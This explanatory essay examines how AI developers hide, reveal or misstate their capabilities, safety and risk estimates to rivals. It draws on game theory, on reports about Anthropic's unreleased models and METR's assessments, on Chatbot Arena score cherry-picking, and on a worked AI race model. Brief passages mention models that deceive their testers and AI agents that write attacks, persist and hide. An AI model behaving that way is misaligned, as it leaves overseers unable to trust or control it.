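# Private and asymmetric information about capabilities and safety among AI competitors

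## What AI developers can and cannot see of one another

A company developing advanced AI knows roughly what its unreleased models can do, how much effort it spends on making them safe, and how dangerous its staff think they are. Its competitors have to infer these things from product launches, published tests, leaks and gossip. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, first in markets such as used cars and insurance, where one side of a bargain knows more than the other. Among AI developers, it affects safety as well as profit. A serious accident at one company could hurt all of them, along with everyone else, and each company decides how careful to be based partly on how careful it thinks the others are and how far ahead it thinks they are.

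### A game with the moves on display

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski et al., 2008) describes a laboratory game in which people facing a shared danger could watch one another. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it held less, they risked losing everything they had left, with a probability that the experimenters had told them at the start.

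An equal split of the target is €20 each, or €2 a round. Whether paying that is worthwhile depends on the probability of loss, and Milinski and colleagues tested three probabilities, with ten groups for each.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses €120 | Expected money left per player if nobody pays | Money left per player if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
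| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk is 90%, a group that pays for protection ends up with five times as much, on average, as a group that pays nothing. At 50% the two groups end up with the same amount, and at 10% players do better by paying nothing. Most of the groups that failed in the 90% version missed by a small margin, which is about the worst way to fail, because their members had paid nearly the full price of protection and still faced the risk.

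*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, a later theoretical paper on the game, describes how the players learned before every decision what each individual had paid in the previous round. They could therefore respond to one another's choices. After round five, a player could check whether the account was near the €60 required by an even pace and see who had fallen short. Someone who had paid nothing so far could still reach a fair share by paying €4 in each of the last five rounds. Meanwhile, the others could cover the gap or hold back until that player started paying.

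The experiment supports only limited conclusions. All three versions displayed the contributions, so it cannot show whether displaying them helped, and the groups in the 10% version failed every time despite seeing every move. There was also no contest to win, so a neighbour's low contribution meant only that the account was short. A developer that discovers a rival's strong new model learns that it is losing and that the common danger may have grown, and these could push it in opposite directions.

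### What a rival can test

Among AI developers, the nearest thing to the display in Milinski's game is the released model. Anyone with an account can test it and compare it with others, and both competitors and outside evaluators do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures how well public models do work relevant to AI research, and reports that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. The study was done for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. Anthropic, a leading American developer, gives an example in *When AI builds itself*. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work on a task for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. So a rival may have full access to a model and still not know exactly how good it is.

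However good tests become, a competitor cannot run an unreleased model. It also cannot tell from a finished product how the developer trained it, how many people worked on safety, which checks they skipped, or whether the next training run has started. Nor can it see what the developer privately believes about the danger. Anthropic similarly says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

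Milinski's players also knew the target, the odds and how much money everyone had started with. AI developers do not agree on how much caution would be enough or on the odds of disaster, so even with a complete record of one another's conduct, they would still disagree about whether their combined caution was enough.

### Terms for who knows what

*Private information* is something that one developer knows and its rivals do not. In March 2026, Anthropic had a model more capable than any it had released. Outsiders, apart from some early customers who were testing it, did not know this until a data leak revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). *Asymmetric information* is the wider situation in which competitors know different things about one another. In the textbook example of a used-car sale, the seller knows the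 car's condition and the buyer does not. The AI case is more complicated because Anthropic and OpenAI each know about their own unreleased models but not the other's.

Economists distinguish *hidden characteristics* from *hidden actions*. An insurer does not know how healthy a new customer is (a hidden characteristic) or how carefully the customer will live once the policy starts (a hidden action). An AI developer's hidden characteristics are its capability and its estimate of the risk. Its hidden actions are chiefly how fast it is going and how much effort it puts into safety. For example, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the company had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, to allow for more security on a recent model. Competitors had no obvious way to observe the delay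 while it was happening, and they still have only the company's word for it. A good test can show what a model is able to do on the day of the test, but actions need continuous monitoring because a developer that has slowed down can speed up again the next day.

Theorists who model AI races as games need to fix who knows what before they can work out how anyone will behave. They use three *information scenarios*, which are assumptions about who knows capabilities:

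- **No information:** nobody knows anyone's capability, their own included. This sounds artificial, but a company that has just begun a large training run does not know what will come out of it.
- **Private information:** each developer knows its own capability and nobody else's. Two companies that each hold an unreleased model, and have told no one how good it is, are in this position.
- **Public information:** everyone knows everyone's capability. Competitors come close to this with models already on sale.

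Real developers are in all three scenarios at once. Their knowledge of their earlier products is more or less public, their knowledge of what they have built since is private, and they may be guessing about the training run in progress as much as their rivals are. How much the private-knowledge scenario matters depends on how much better the companies' internal models are than their released ones.

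### The gap between internal and released models

The best-documented case is Anthropic's "Model 2", an internal model mentioned in a risk report that the company published in August 2026. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) described it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model at the time. Staff used both models heavily for coding, for generating data and for agentic work (tasks that a model carries out autonomously over many steps). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell, so an unreleased model is not necessarily a sign of a hidden lead. According to the risk report, the improvement was also smaller than the one from Opus 4.6, an earlier model, to Mythos. Still, a model that writes code and generates data inside the company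 may be helping to build its successors, and a rival that looks only at the company's product list would not see this.

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The appendix listed four unreleased models, according to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic had trained one of them in 2022, Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The public models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5. Model 4's lead of 4.1 points over Opus 5.5 is about twice the gap between the two public models. I would call that a clear lead, though 新智元 treats it as an enormous one.

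Outsiders learned about both models quickly, within weeks of training for Model 2 and within about two months for Model 4, because Anthropic chose to publish one report and to give METR access for the other. But they learned few details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A competitor who reads the assessment therefore gets METR's broad conclusions about risk but little of the evidence behind them.

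Mills's account is more dramatic. More than two dozen sources told her about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources are anonymous and some have strong views about what their employers should do, so "far more powerful" is hard to quantify. But some of the models' results are public. A mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude that the public cannot use to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model has helped that company with hundreds of mathematical proofs. Rivals can draw conclusions from results like these without access to the models. The results are also compatible with a four-point lead on an index, since a composite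 score can move modestly while a model pulls far ahead in one field.

In its August report, Anthropic publicly raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", but it gave METR more detail than the public on how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

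These statements do not contradict each other, but a reader of the public version would have concluded "less than two", and a reader of the private version "about two, and possibly more". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but judged that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

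Nearly all of this detail concerns Anthropic, a comparatively open company, and does not show that Anthropic's gap is the widest. Theorists have begun to take the gap seriously. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms, each of which sees the other's internal progress only after a delay.

### What researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company. On a looser count, 17 of the 25 expected companies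 or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use.

Interviewees most often cited keeping a competitive advantage as a reason for holding models back. Those who expected release argued that companies that need to raise billions from investors have to show revenue. The founder of a startup said, "Holding a model back is expensive." Three interviewees doubted that secrecy would work, because staff change jobs, spies exist and rivals often make the same discovery independently. One PhD student predicted that a company would keep its large model private and sell cheaper models trained on the large one's outputs.

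The sample is small and not random. The researchers invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and they used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. The forecast has held up reasonably well, and the mixed answer looks most accurate. A year later, Anthropic was selling models within a few points of its strongest known model and using stronger ones internally.

Interviewees who expected internal use were also more likely to worry about the lack of outside scrutiny, and almost all of the 25 favoured some kind of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. They favoured it largely because of what the public and governments could do with the information. But competitors could read public reports too, and may use them to match a rival's restraint or to work out how much faster they need to move. It is unclear whether rivals would behave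 more safely if they knew more about one another.

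## Why developers hide or misstate their capabilities, safety and risk

If competitors take risks because they know too little about one another, the simplest remedy would be to talk. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that governments on the edge of war often fail to do this because they have good reasons to mislead each other, and know it. Much of the argument applies to AI companies.

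### Why talking may not help

Fearon, a political scientist, imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are sure of winning, each values the war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both sides $80. At least one of them must be wrong. If they pooled what they knew about their armies, they would find out which, and could then settle. So private information explains the war only if something also stops the two sides from sharing it.

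Fearon's explanation is that each side also wants a bigger share. A weak state gains by posing as a strong one, because a frightened opponent demands less. A strong state may hide its strength, because a war plan loses much of its value once the enemy knows it. In Fearon's model, one state can announce anything without penalty before its opponent decides how much to demand. Unless the opponent chooses its demand at random, it demands the same amount whatever it hears. If some announcement led to a smaller demand, a state would make it whether or not it was willing to fight, so the opponent would learn nothing from it.

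One of Fearon's examples is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and the Russians did not know how much the Japanese army had improved. Most historians think that Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced its chances.

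A state can make its claims more believable by taking a costly step that a bluffer would be more reluctant to take, such as mobilising troops. Fearon warns that this can raise the risk of war. AI developers face a milder version of the problem. Releasing a model is the most convincing way to show how strong it is, but also gives competitors something to study and a reason to hurry.

AI companies mostly compete for customers without negotiating with one another, so Fearon's argument fits them best when they discuss a joint slowdown and each wants the others to think it could win a race. The argument fits governments better. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies it to states in the period before one of them builds superintelligence. Its author worries more about Fearon's other main explanation for war, which is that rivals cannot trust each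 other to keep a deal, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is today.

### Who gains from overstating and understating

A developer's statements reach several audiences, and it would like them to believe different things.

| | Reasons to overstate | Reasons to understate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Attract investors, recruits and customers; discourage rivals | Avoid stricter regulation; surprise rivals, or avoid provoking them |
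| Safety level | Reassure customers, regulators and recruits; persuade rivals that restraint is mutual | Please customers who dislike safeguards and investors who fear delay |
| Risk estimate | Suggest to investors that the product is powerful; win rules that burden competitors; persuade rivals to slow down | Keep regulators from blocking a release; reassure customers, and investors who fear lawsuits |

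These motives conflict when it comes to capability. A company raising money wants to appear ahead, but may also want competitors to learn as late as possible that a new method works. It cannot easily do both in public, because competitors see the same statements as investors. In private it can tell different people different amounts, as Anthropic did when it gave METR a fuller account of its research speed-up than it gave the public. Boasting may make rivals give up, but it can also backfire by making them speed up, as the United States did in the late 1950s in response to a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist.

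Nearly everyone a developer talks to would prefer its safety level to be high, so outsiders should expect it to call itself careful whether or not it is. One exception is that a developer might want rivals to think it reckless, hoping they would back off first, though it would have to hide that impression from everyone else.

Risk estimates are the hardest to interpret, because a company can profit from a high or a low one. A low estimate makes it easier to release and sell a model. Critics of Anthropic think the company gains more from high estimates.

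### The charge that warnings are self-serving

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, let outside evaluators work inside their organizations, agree on common limits and seek a similar arrangement with China. The blogger Rod Trent (2026) replied in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic uses fear to sell itself.

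Trent's accusation is partly about marketing. A company that says its product might kill people implies that the product is powerful, which impresses investors, recruits and legislators. The accusation is also about competition, because audits, incident reports and approval procedures require lawyers and staff, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Trent quotes the investor David Sacks, who called Anthropic's approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was using fear to shape the rules in its own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public.

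Neither critic thinks the danger is invented. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to the business. Trent accepts that groups of AI agents that can write attacks, persist and hide are a real security problem. A developer's motive for warning of danger is a reason to discount the warning, but it does not make the warning false. Developers also have strong motives to play danger down.

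A warning is more credible when the speaker loses something by giving it. Trent reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned days before the essay appeared and said that the people building these systems sincerely believe they could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone who has just quit has less to gain from the company's marketing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Anthropic has also proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model, which would restrict companies with the strongest models the most.

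Other evidence supports the critics. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause under certain conditions. Actually pausing would have been a very costly signal. Anthropic explained that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That may well be true, but a company that cared only about winning could give the same explanation.

The accusation about competition is weaker than it looks. Trent complains that New York's RAISE Act and similar bills use thresholds such as a $100 million training run, a cost that would ruin a start-up. But a start-up that cannot afford such a run would fall below the threshold, so the rules would mainly burden companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX also quickly agreed with Amodei, which would be odd if the plan helped only Anthropic. They may share his worry, or they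 may all favor rules that suit big companies. The critics have a better case against particular rules than against the risk estimates behind them.

### When cheap talk is informative

*Cheap talk* is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that whether such a statement is worthless depends on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing, although Fearon's model might suggest that it always is.

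In their example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

A developer's claim to be careful usually resembles the second version of Sally's story, since both careful and careless developers want others to think they are careful. A warning about a specific flaw may be closer to the first version. Suppose a company discovers that a common training method teaches models to deceive their testers. If an accident at a competitor would also hurt the company, the company has a reason to tell that competitor the truth. The competitor might still wonder whether the company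 is trying to scare it away from a useful method.

Many cases lie in between. A developer may want investors to think its next model is somewhat better than it is, but not so much better that the launch disappoints them. Farrell and Rabin describe a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that vague statements can be credible here even though precise ones are not. Suppose, for example, that a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its developer always wants investors to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. If it announces an exact number, it will add 0.1, investors will subtract 0.1, and it will then want to add more. But investors can believe the developer if it instead says "modest" when quality is below 0.3 and "strong" when it is above. They then assume the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "modest" and 0.65 for "strong". A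 developer at 0.2 would like investors to believe 0.3. Saying "strong" would overshoot that by 0.35, while "modest" falls short by only 0.15, so it truthfully says "modest".

If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, listeners would learn nothing even from the two words. Descriptions of risk as "low" or "very low" sound evasive, but listeners may have better grounds to believe them than a decimal, which may be one reason companies use them.

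Real companies also face consequences for lying, because employees leak, courts impose penalties and customers eventually try the product. The economist Kartik models this intermediate case, in which speakers can lie but are penalized for it. In his model, speakers almost always claim to be better than they are, and some with different true qualities make the same top claim. For AI, this means listeners should discount what developers say about their safety, and will have the most trouble telling apart developers that all claim to be excellent.

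### Why silence should look bad

When others can check what a developer discloses, known as *verifiable disclosure*, the developer can keep quiet but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the consequence with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller can put any true statement on the label. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague or silent.

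Economists call the general version *unravelling*. Consider three developers with safety levels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Outsiders know the three levels but not which developer has which, and each developer's reward equals the safety level that outsiders credit it with. If all three are silent, outsiders credit each with the average, 0.6. The safest developer can raise its reward to 0.9 by publishing proof of its level, so it does. The average of the two silent developers is now 0.45, so the middle developer also publishes, which raises its reward by 0.15. Outsiders then know that the last developer's level is 0.3, even if it publishes nothing.

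Now suppose that disclosing reduces a developer's payoff by 0.2, for instance because it has to pay for tests and reveal details that help its competitors. The best developer still benefits from disclosing, since its gain of 0.3 exceeds that loss. The middle developer would gain only 0.15, so it stays silent like the worst one, and outsiders credit both with 0.45.

| Safety level | Reward if all are silent | Reward if disclosure is free | Reward if disclosure costs 0.2 |
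|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The cost of disclosing benefits the worst developer at the expense of the middle one. This result also depends on what outsiders expect. If they already assumed that any silent developer was the 0.3 one, the middle developer would gain 0.3 by disclosing, which exceeds the 0.2 cost, so it would disclose. Both outcomes are stable, so a custom of publishing safety results could last once established, even though it might not start on its own.

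### Other reasons to stay silent

Factors other than cost can also stop unravelling. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) review research on consumer markets and list many of these factors, several of which apply well to AI developers.

The theory assumes that sellers know their own quality. An AI developer may not know its safety level, so its silence could mean ignorance instead of bad news. Suppose a developer is equally likely to have a safety level of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, and there is a 50% chance that it has measured it. Disclosure is free. If it finds 0.9 or 0.6, it publishes the result. If it publishes nothing, there is a three-in-four chance that it never measured, in which case its level averages 0.6, and a one-in-four chance that it found 0.3. Outsiders therefore estimate its level at 0.525. A developer that found 0.3 benefits from staying silent, because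 outsiders can't distinguish it from one that never measured.

Buyers also have to notice when a developer discloses nothing and treat that as a bad sign. Dranove and Jin mention hospital patients, who may keep believing their own doctors are above average when they have seen no evidence either way. Large investors and regulators are presumably more suspicious than the average chatbot user. Safety also has several aspects, such as resistance to misuse, protection against theft and the model's own behaviour. A developer can publish results only for the aspect on which it does best, and a rule that requires disclosure of one aspect may lead it to neglect the others.

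Sometimes every company in an industry prefers to stay silent about risk, including those with safer products. Cigarette companies were reluctant to reveal the long-term harm of smoking even if their own brands were less harmful than others, because the comparison would have reminded customers that all cigarettes were dangerous. Similarly, an AI developer that published a 5% chance of catastrophe to show that its rival's was 10% might remind customers that both companies' systems were dangerous. Companies may also worry that if they publish good results, people will expect them to publish later ones, which may be worse.

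*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a problem that also appears in model announcements. A salesman has many pieces of data about a product. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, he ends up revealing everything that matters. But if they can absorb only a few results, he reports the most favourable ones. Sensible buyers then assume that the missing results are no better than the worst one he reported. They are not fooled on average, but they know less than if they had seen all the data.

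### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, which investors and journalists follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate vision leaderboard. It also found 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic labs.

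Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the models are equally good, because each score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company behind the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it picks its best score. LMArena has a stronger point about the size of the effect. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions added about 100 points, though elsewhere they give about 50 points for twenty versions.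 LMArena replied that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes come in.

A rough calculation gives an inflation between the two sides' estimates. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes would narrow the margins and reduce the inflation, which is consistent with LMArena's figure. A boost of 10 to 20 points can move a model past several competitors, but it is too small to make a weak model look strong.

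The developers could leave these scores unpublished without saying anything false. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and open to everyone. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site's first replies avoided the main issue, that companies could cherry-pick scores. LMArena later promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

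The case of Meta's Maverick, a Llama 4 model, comes closer to misstatement. Maverick reached second place, and users wondered why the model they had been given seemed worse. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article, Meta may have entered a slightly different version optimised for conversation. If so, anyone who took the score to describe the public model was misled, whether or not Meta intended it.

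The dispute also shows how easily a difference in definitions can look like dishonesty. LMArena accused Singh and colleagues of claiming that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and said the true figure was 40.9%. But the researchers had reported 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, which they acknowledge in the paper, since several of them work at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised.

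### Missing safety reports and understated capability

A missing safety report is harder to interpret than a missing benchmark score. The developer may have found something alarming, tested very little, or given its staff too little time to write the report before the launch. An outsider who knows only that the report is missing cannot tell which. A late report is somewhat better because readers can eventually judge the results, but by then customers have been using the model without that information.

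Requiring companies to publish everything they find would not necessarily fix this. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that such a rule can make sellers investigate their products less. A drug company that must report every side effect may run fewer studies of side effects. Similarly, an AI developer could skip the tests most likely to reveal serious problems and truthfully report that it had found none. A rule would have to cover both the tests a company runs and the results it publishes.

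The clearest example of a developer playing down its capabilities is the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic wrote there that the research speed-up was less than twofold, but left out the private version's caveat that it might be higher. The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, so it is not a proven misstatement, but the omission left readers more certain than the company was.

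Besides wanting to look safe, developers may withhold information to avoid helping competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions in METR's later assessment. This is the disclosure cost from the three-developer example. It is probably much higher for capability than for safety, because the details that prove a model is strong may also help a competitor build one.

Readers of the August report could still have used Grossman's reasoning if they suspected that Anthropic wanted its research to look slower than it was. If the speed-up had been well below 1.5, the company could have said "less than 1.5", which would have been more reassuring. It said "less than two", so these readers would have correctly guessed that the figure was close to two.

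## The view that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. It presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The teams behave most safely when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If they badly want to beat each other, they usually take more risks when they know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. On the other hand, a developer that doesn't know its competitors' capabilities may overestimate them and cut corners for no reason, which suggests that this knowledge could also make a race safer.

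Researchers still build on the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. The model is also small enough to work through by hand.

### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability, x, which is how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions. The capabilities are independent random numbers between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level matters, because no other team finishes.

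Going from no precautions to total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. If μ is 10, a strong team can be completely safe and still beat most rivals. If μ is 0.5, the strongest possible team taking every precaution loses to the weakest possible team taking none.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster. Its payoff from a rival's success is therefore 0.6. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

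A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount becomes slightly more likely to win, but if it was going to win anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. So if a team chooses a safety level strictly between 0 and 1, the gain and the loss from a tiny cut must be equal.

### When nobody knows any capability

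Teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities have no reason to act differently from one another, so all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

A team that cuts its safety by ε also beats a rival that would have finished less than ε ahead of it. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams there are. With more rivals, one of them is more likely to be just ahead, but the team is less likely to beat the rest, and these effects cancel out.

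Winning at safety s is worth s on average, and losing to a rival with the same safety is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win is worth se. The total gain from the cut is ε × se/μ. The loss is ε × 1/n, since the extra danger only matters if the team would have won anyway. Setting these equal gives

s = μ/(en),

or 1 if that is larger than 1. Teams are more careful when capability matters more, and less careful when they have more rivals or dislike them more. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives s = 1, so there is no risk of disaster.

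Armstrong and colleagues thought this scenario was close to the state of AI research at the time. Organisations knew how much money and talent they had, but not how hard AI was or which methods would work, so they effectively did not know their own capability. That was more plausible in 2013 than it is now, when companies can test successively better internal models.

### When each team knows only its own capability

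Now a team can choose its safety according to its capability, x. A more capable team still gets a higher score after the deduction for its precautions, because otherwise it would do better by giving up some of its capability. The most capable team therefore always wins.

With two teams, a team of capability x wins if its rival's capability is lower, which happens with probability x/μ. The added risk from cutting safety by ε therefore lowers its expected payoff by ε × x/μ.

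A team gains from cutting safety when the cut lets it overtake a slightly stronger rival. Stronger teams spend some of their extra capability on safety, so scores are closer together than capabilities are. If safety rises by k for each extra point of capability, the score rises by 1 − k. Cutting safety by ε therefore lets a team overtake a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher. The rival falls in that range with probability ε/((1 − k)μ), and overtaking it is again worth se.

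Setting the gain equal to the loss gives se/(1 − k) = x. If safety is proportional to capability, so that s = kx, this becomes ke = 1 − k, and k is 1/(1 + e). With n teams, there are n − 1 rivals that could be just ahead, so e(n − 1) takes the place of e:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability. If μ = 2, the better of the two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

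The race becomes more dangerous when teams learn their own capabilities, because weak teams then know that they are weak. A weak team has little to lose from recklessness, since it probably would not have won anyway. In the no-information race, the same team thought it had an even chance of winning and was careful. Strong teams cannot offset this by taking more care, because they were already completely safe.

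### When everyone knows every capability

Call the lead of the most capable team over the next one Δ, and suppose that the leader chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower prefers to let the leader win as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

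s = Δ/e,

or 1 if its lead is larger than e. If the leader were any safer, the follower would overtake it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get the same result as a limiting case of a more general model. They also show that the follower chooses a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e, which gives it the same score as the leader. The leader wins the tie but would lose the race if it added any precautions.

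With two teams and μ = 2, the average lead is 2/3. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. This cap lowers the leader's average safety from 2/3 to 7/12, so the risk of disaster is 5/12. At this level of enmity, the risk is therefore 0 if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

### Weak teams and close rivals

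The winning team is reckless under private information when its own capability is low, and under public information when its rival's capability is close to its own. Two pairs of teams illustrate the difference, again with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
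| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | 0% |

A team with a capability of 1.9 knows that it will probably win, so under private information it chooses a safety level of 0.95. If it learns that its rival is at 1.8, it has to lower its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead. A team at 1.2 is less sure of winning and takes a substantial risk, which turns out to be unnecessary if its rival is at 0.2.

Public information leads to a higher average risk of disaster because close races are more common than races between two weak teams. Under private information, the risk is above 50% only if both teams have capabilities below 1, which happens 25% of the time. Under public information, it is above 50% whenever the lead is less than 0.5, which happens 44% of the time.

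As μ grows and teams' capabilities spread out, the risk under public information becomes larger relative to the risk under private information. The winner is weak only if every team is weak, and with n teams the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. A close race requires only that the top two teams be near each other, so its probability falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams, doubling a large μ cuts the risk to about a quarter under private information but only to about half under public information.

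| μ (two teams, enmity 1) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.3% | 5% |

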